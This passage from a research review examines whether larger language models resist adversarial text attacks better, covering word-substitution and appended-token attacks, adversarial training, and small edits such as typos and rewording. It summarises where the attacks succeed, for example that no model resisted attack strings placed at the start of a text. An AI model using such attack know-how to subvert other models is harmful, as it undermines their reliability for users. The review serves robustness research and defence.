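| Llama-7b | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama-13b | 82.4% | 81.2% |

Within the OPT family, a hundredfold increase in size raised accuracy under attack by 13.8 points on IMDB, but clean accuracy also rose, by 8.2 points. On SST-2, accuracy under attack rose by 4.6 points and clean accuracy by 8.5, so the attack flipped a slightly larger share of the biggest model's correct predictions (18.5%, compared with 15.9% for the smallest). T5 became less robust and then recovered on SST-2 as it grew. (For T5-11b on IMDB, the paper gives 31.0% in one table and 49.0% in another.)

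Model family matters far more than size here. OPT-125m kept twice the accuracy of T5-3b under attack on IMDB, with about a twenty-fourth of the parameters. Yang and colleagues attribute this to architecture, since T5 has a separate encoder and decoder while OPT and Llama have only a decoder. Another possible explanation is that gradient-guided search works less well on OPT and Llama. The attack also doesn't always preserve meaning. In one restaurant review, it replaced "messed" in "Waitress messed up 2 orders" with "eventhough".

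Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied size more systematically in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They fine-tuned classifiers from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and from Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. Their attacks append a string of 10 or 25 tokens to the text, so the results are only indirect evidence about synonym substitutions and typos.

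Without adversarial training, the benefit of size depended on the task. The main attack succeeded on almost every IMDB review that the smallest Pythia model had classified correctly, but on fewer than 20% of those that the largest had. On a spam task, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made Pythia easier to attack. On a third task, comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam. Size generally made less difference in this family, and Howe and colleagues think its enormous pretraining dataset may be part of the reason.

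Adversarial training helped much more reliably. Each round generated 200 new attacked texts against the current model, then trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total. Training preserved any advantage they had at the start but didn't widen it.

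Larger models did cope better when the attack changed. After training against strings at the end of a text, large models also resisted strings inserted 90% of the way through, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model resisted strings placed at the beginning. At every size, doubling computing effort helped the attacker more than the defender, although this advantage shrank as models grew.

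### Generative models and small edits

Recent studies of generative models compare existing models of different sizes. *FLUKE* (2025) altered mathematical word problems and gave them to three versions of Llama 3.1. Its unrobustness score, in percent, is lower for models that the changes affect less:

| Change | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
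| Capitalisation | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Punctuation | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Active or passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |

Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters helped with all four. The largest model was worse than the middle one on three of them and no better on the fourth.

Typos also change how a word splits into tokens, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) isolates this effect by changing the split but not the letters. On multilingual mathematical problems, a model with 4 billion parameters lost 21.1% of its score when words were split randomly, and a model with 14 billion lost 16.2%, although the two were about equally accurate with the normal split. Across the study's tasks, most of the improvement in robustness came between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

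Compression has mixed effects on the robustness of generative models. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) compared 12 code-generating models before and after quantisation. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters generally resisted word changes better afterwards, but the effect on resistance to character changes varied with the model and dataset.

These comparisons don't test a training objective, because models of different sizes can also differ in their training data and later tuning. None of the studies trains the same generative model with and without a complexity penalty and compares the two under typos, synonyms or rewordings. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) addresses a related problem by combining adversarial training with fine-tuning methods that adjust few parameters. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) studies "input sequence variations", but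 these are malicious instructions, hidden triggers and attacks on agents, not small edits that preserve meaning.

The closest evidence is still the modest gain that Jukić and Šnajder measured from JacHess on LLaMA-2-7b. They tested it on randomly corrupted GLUE texts, not on adversarial attacks or open-ended generation.
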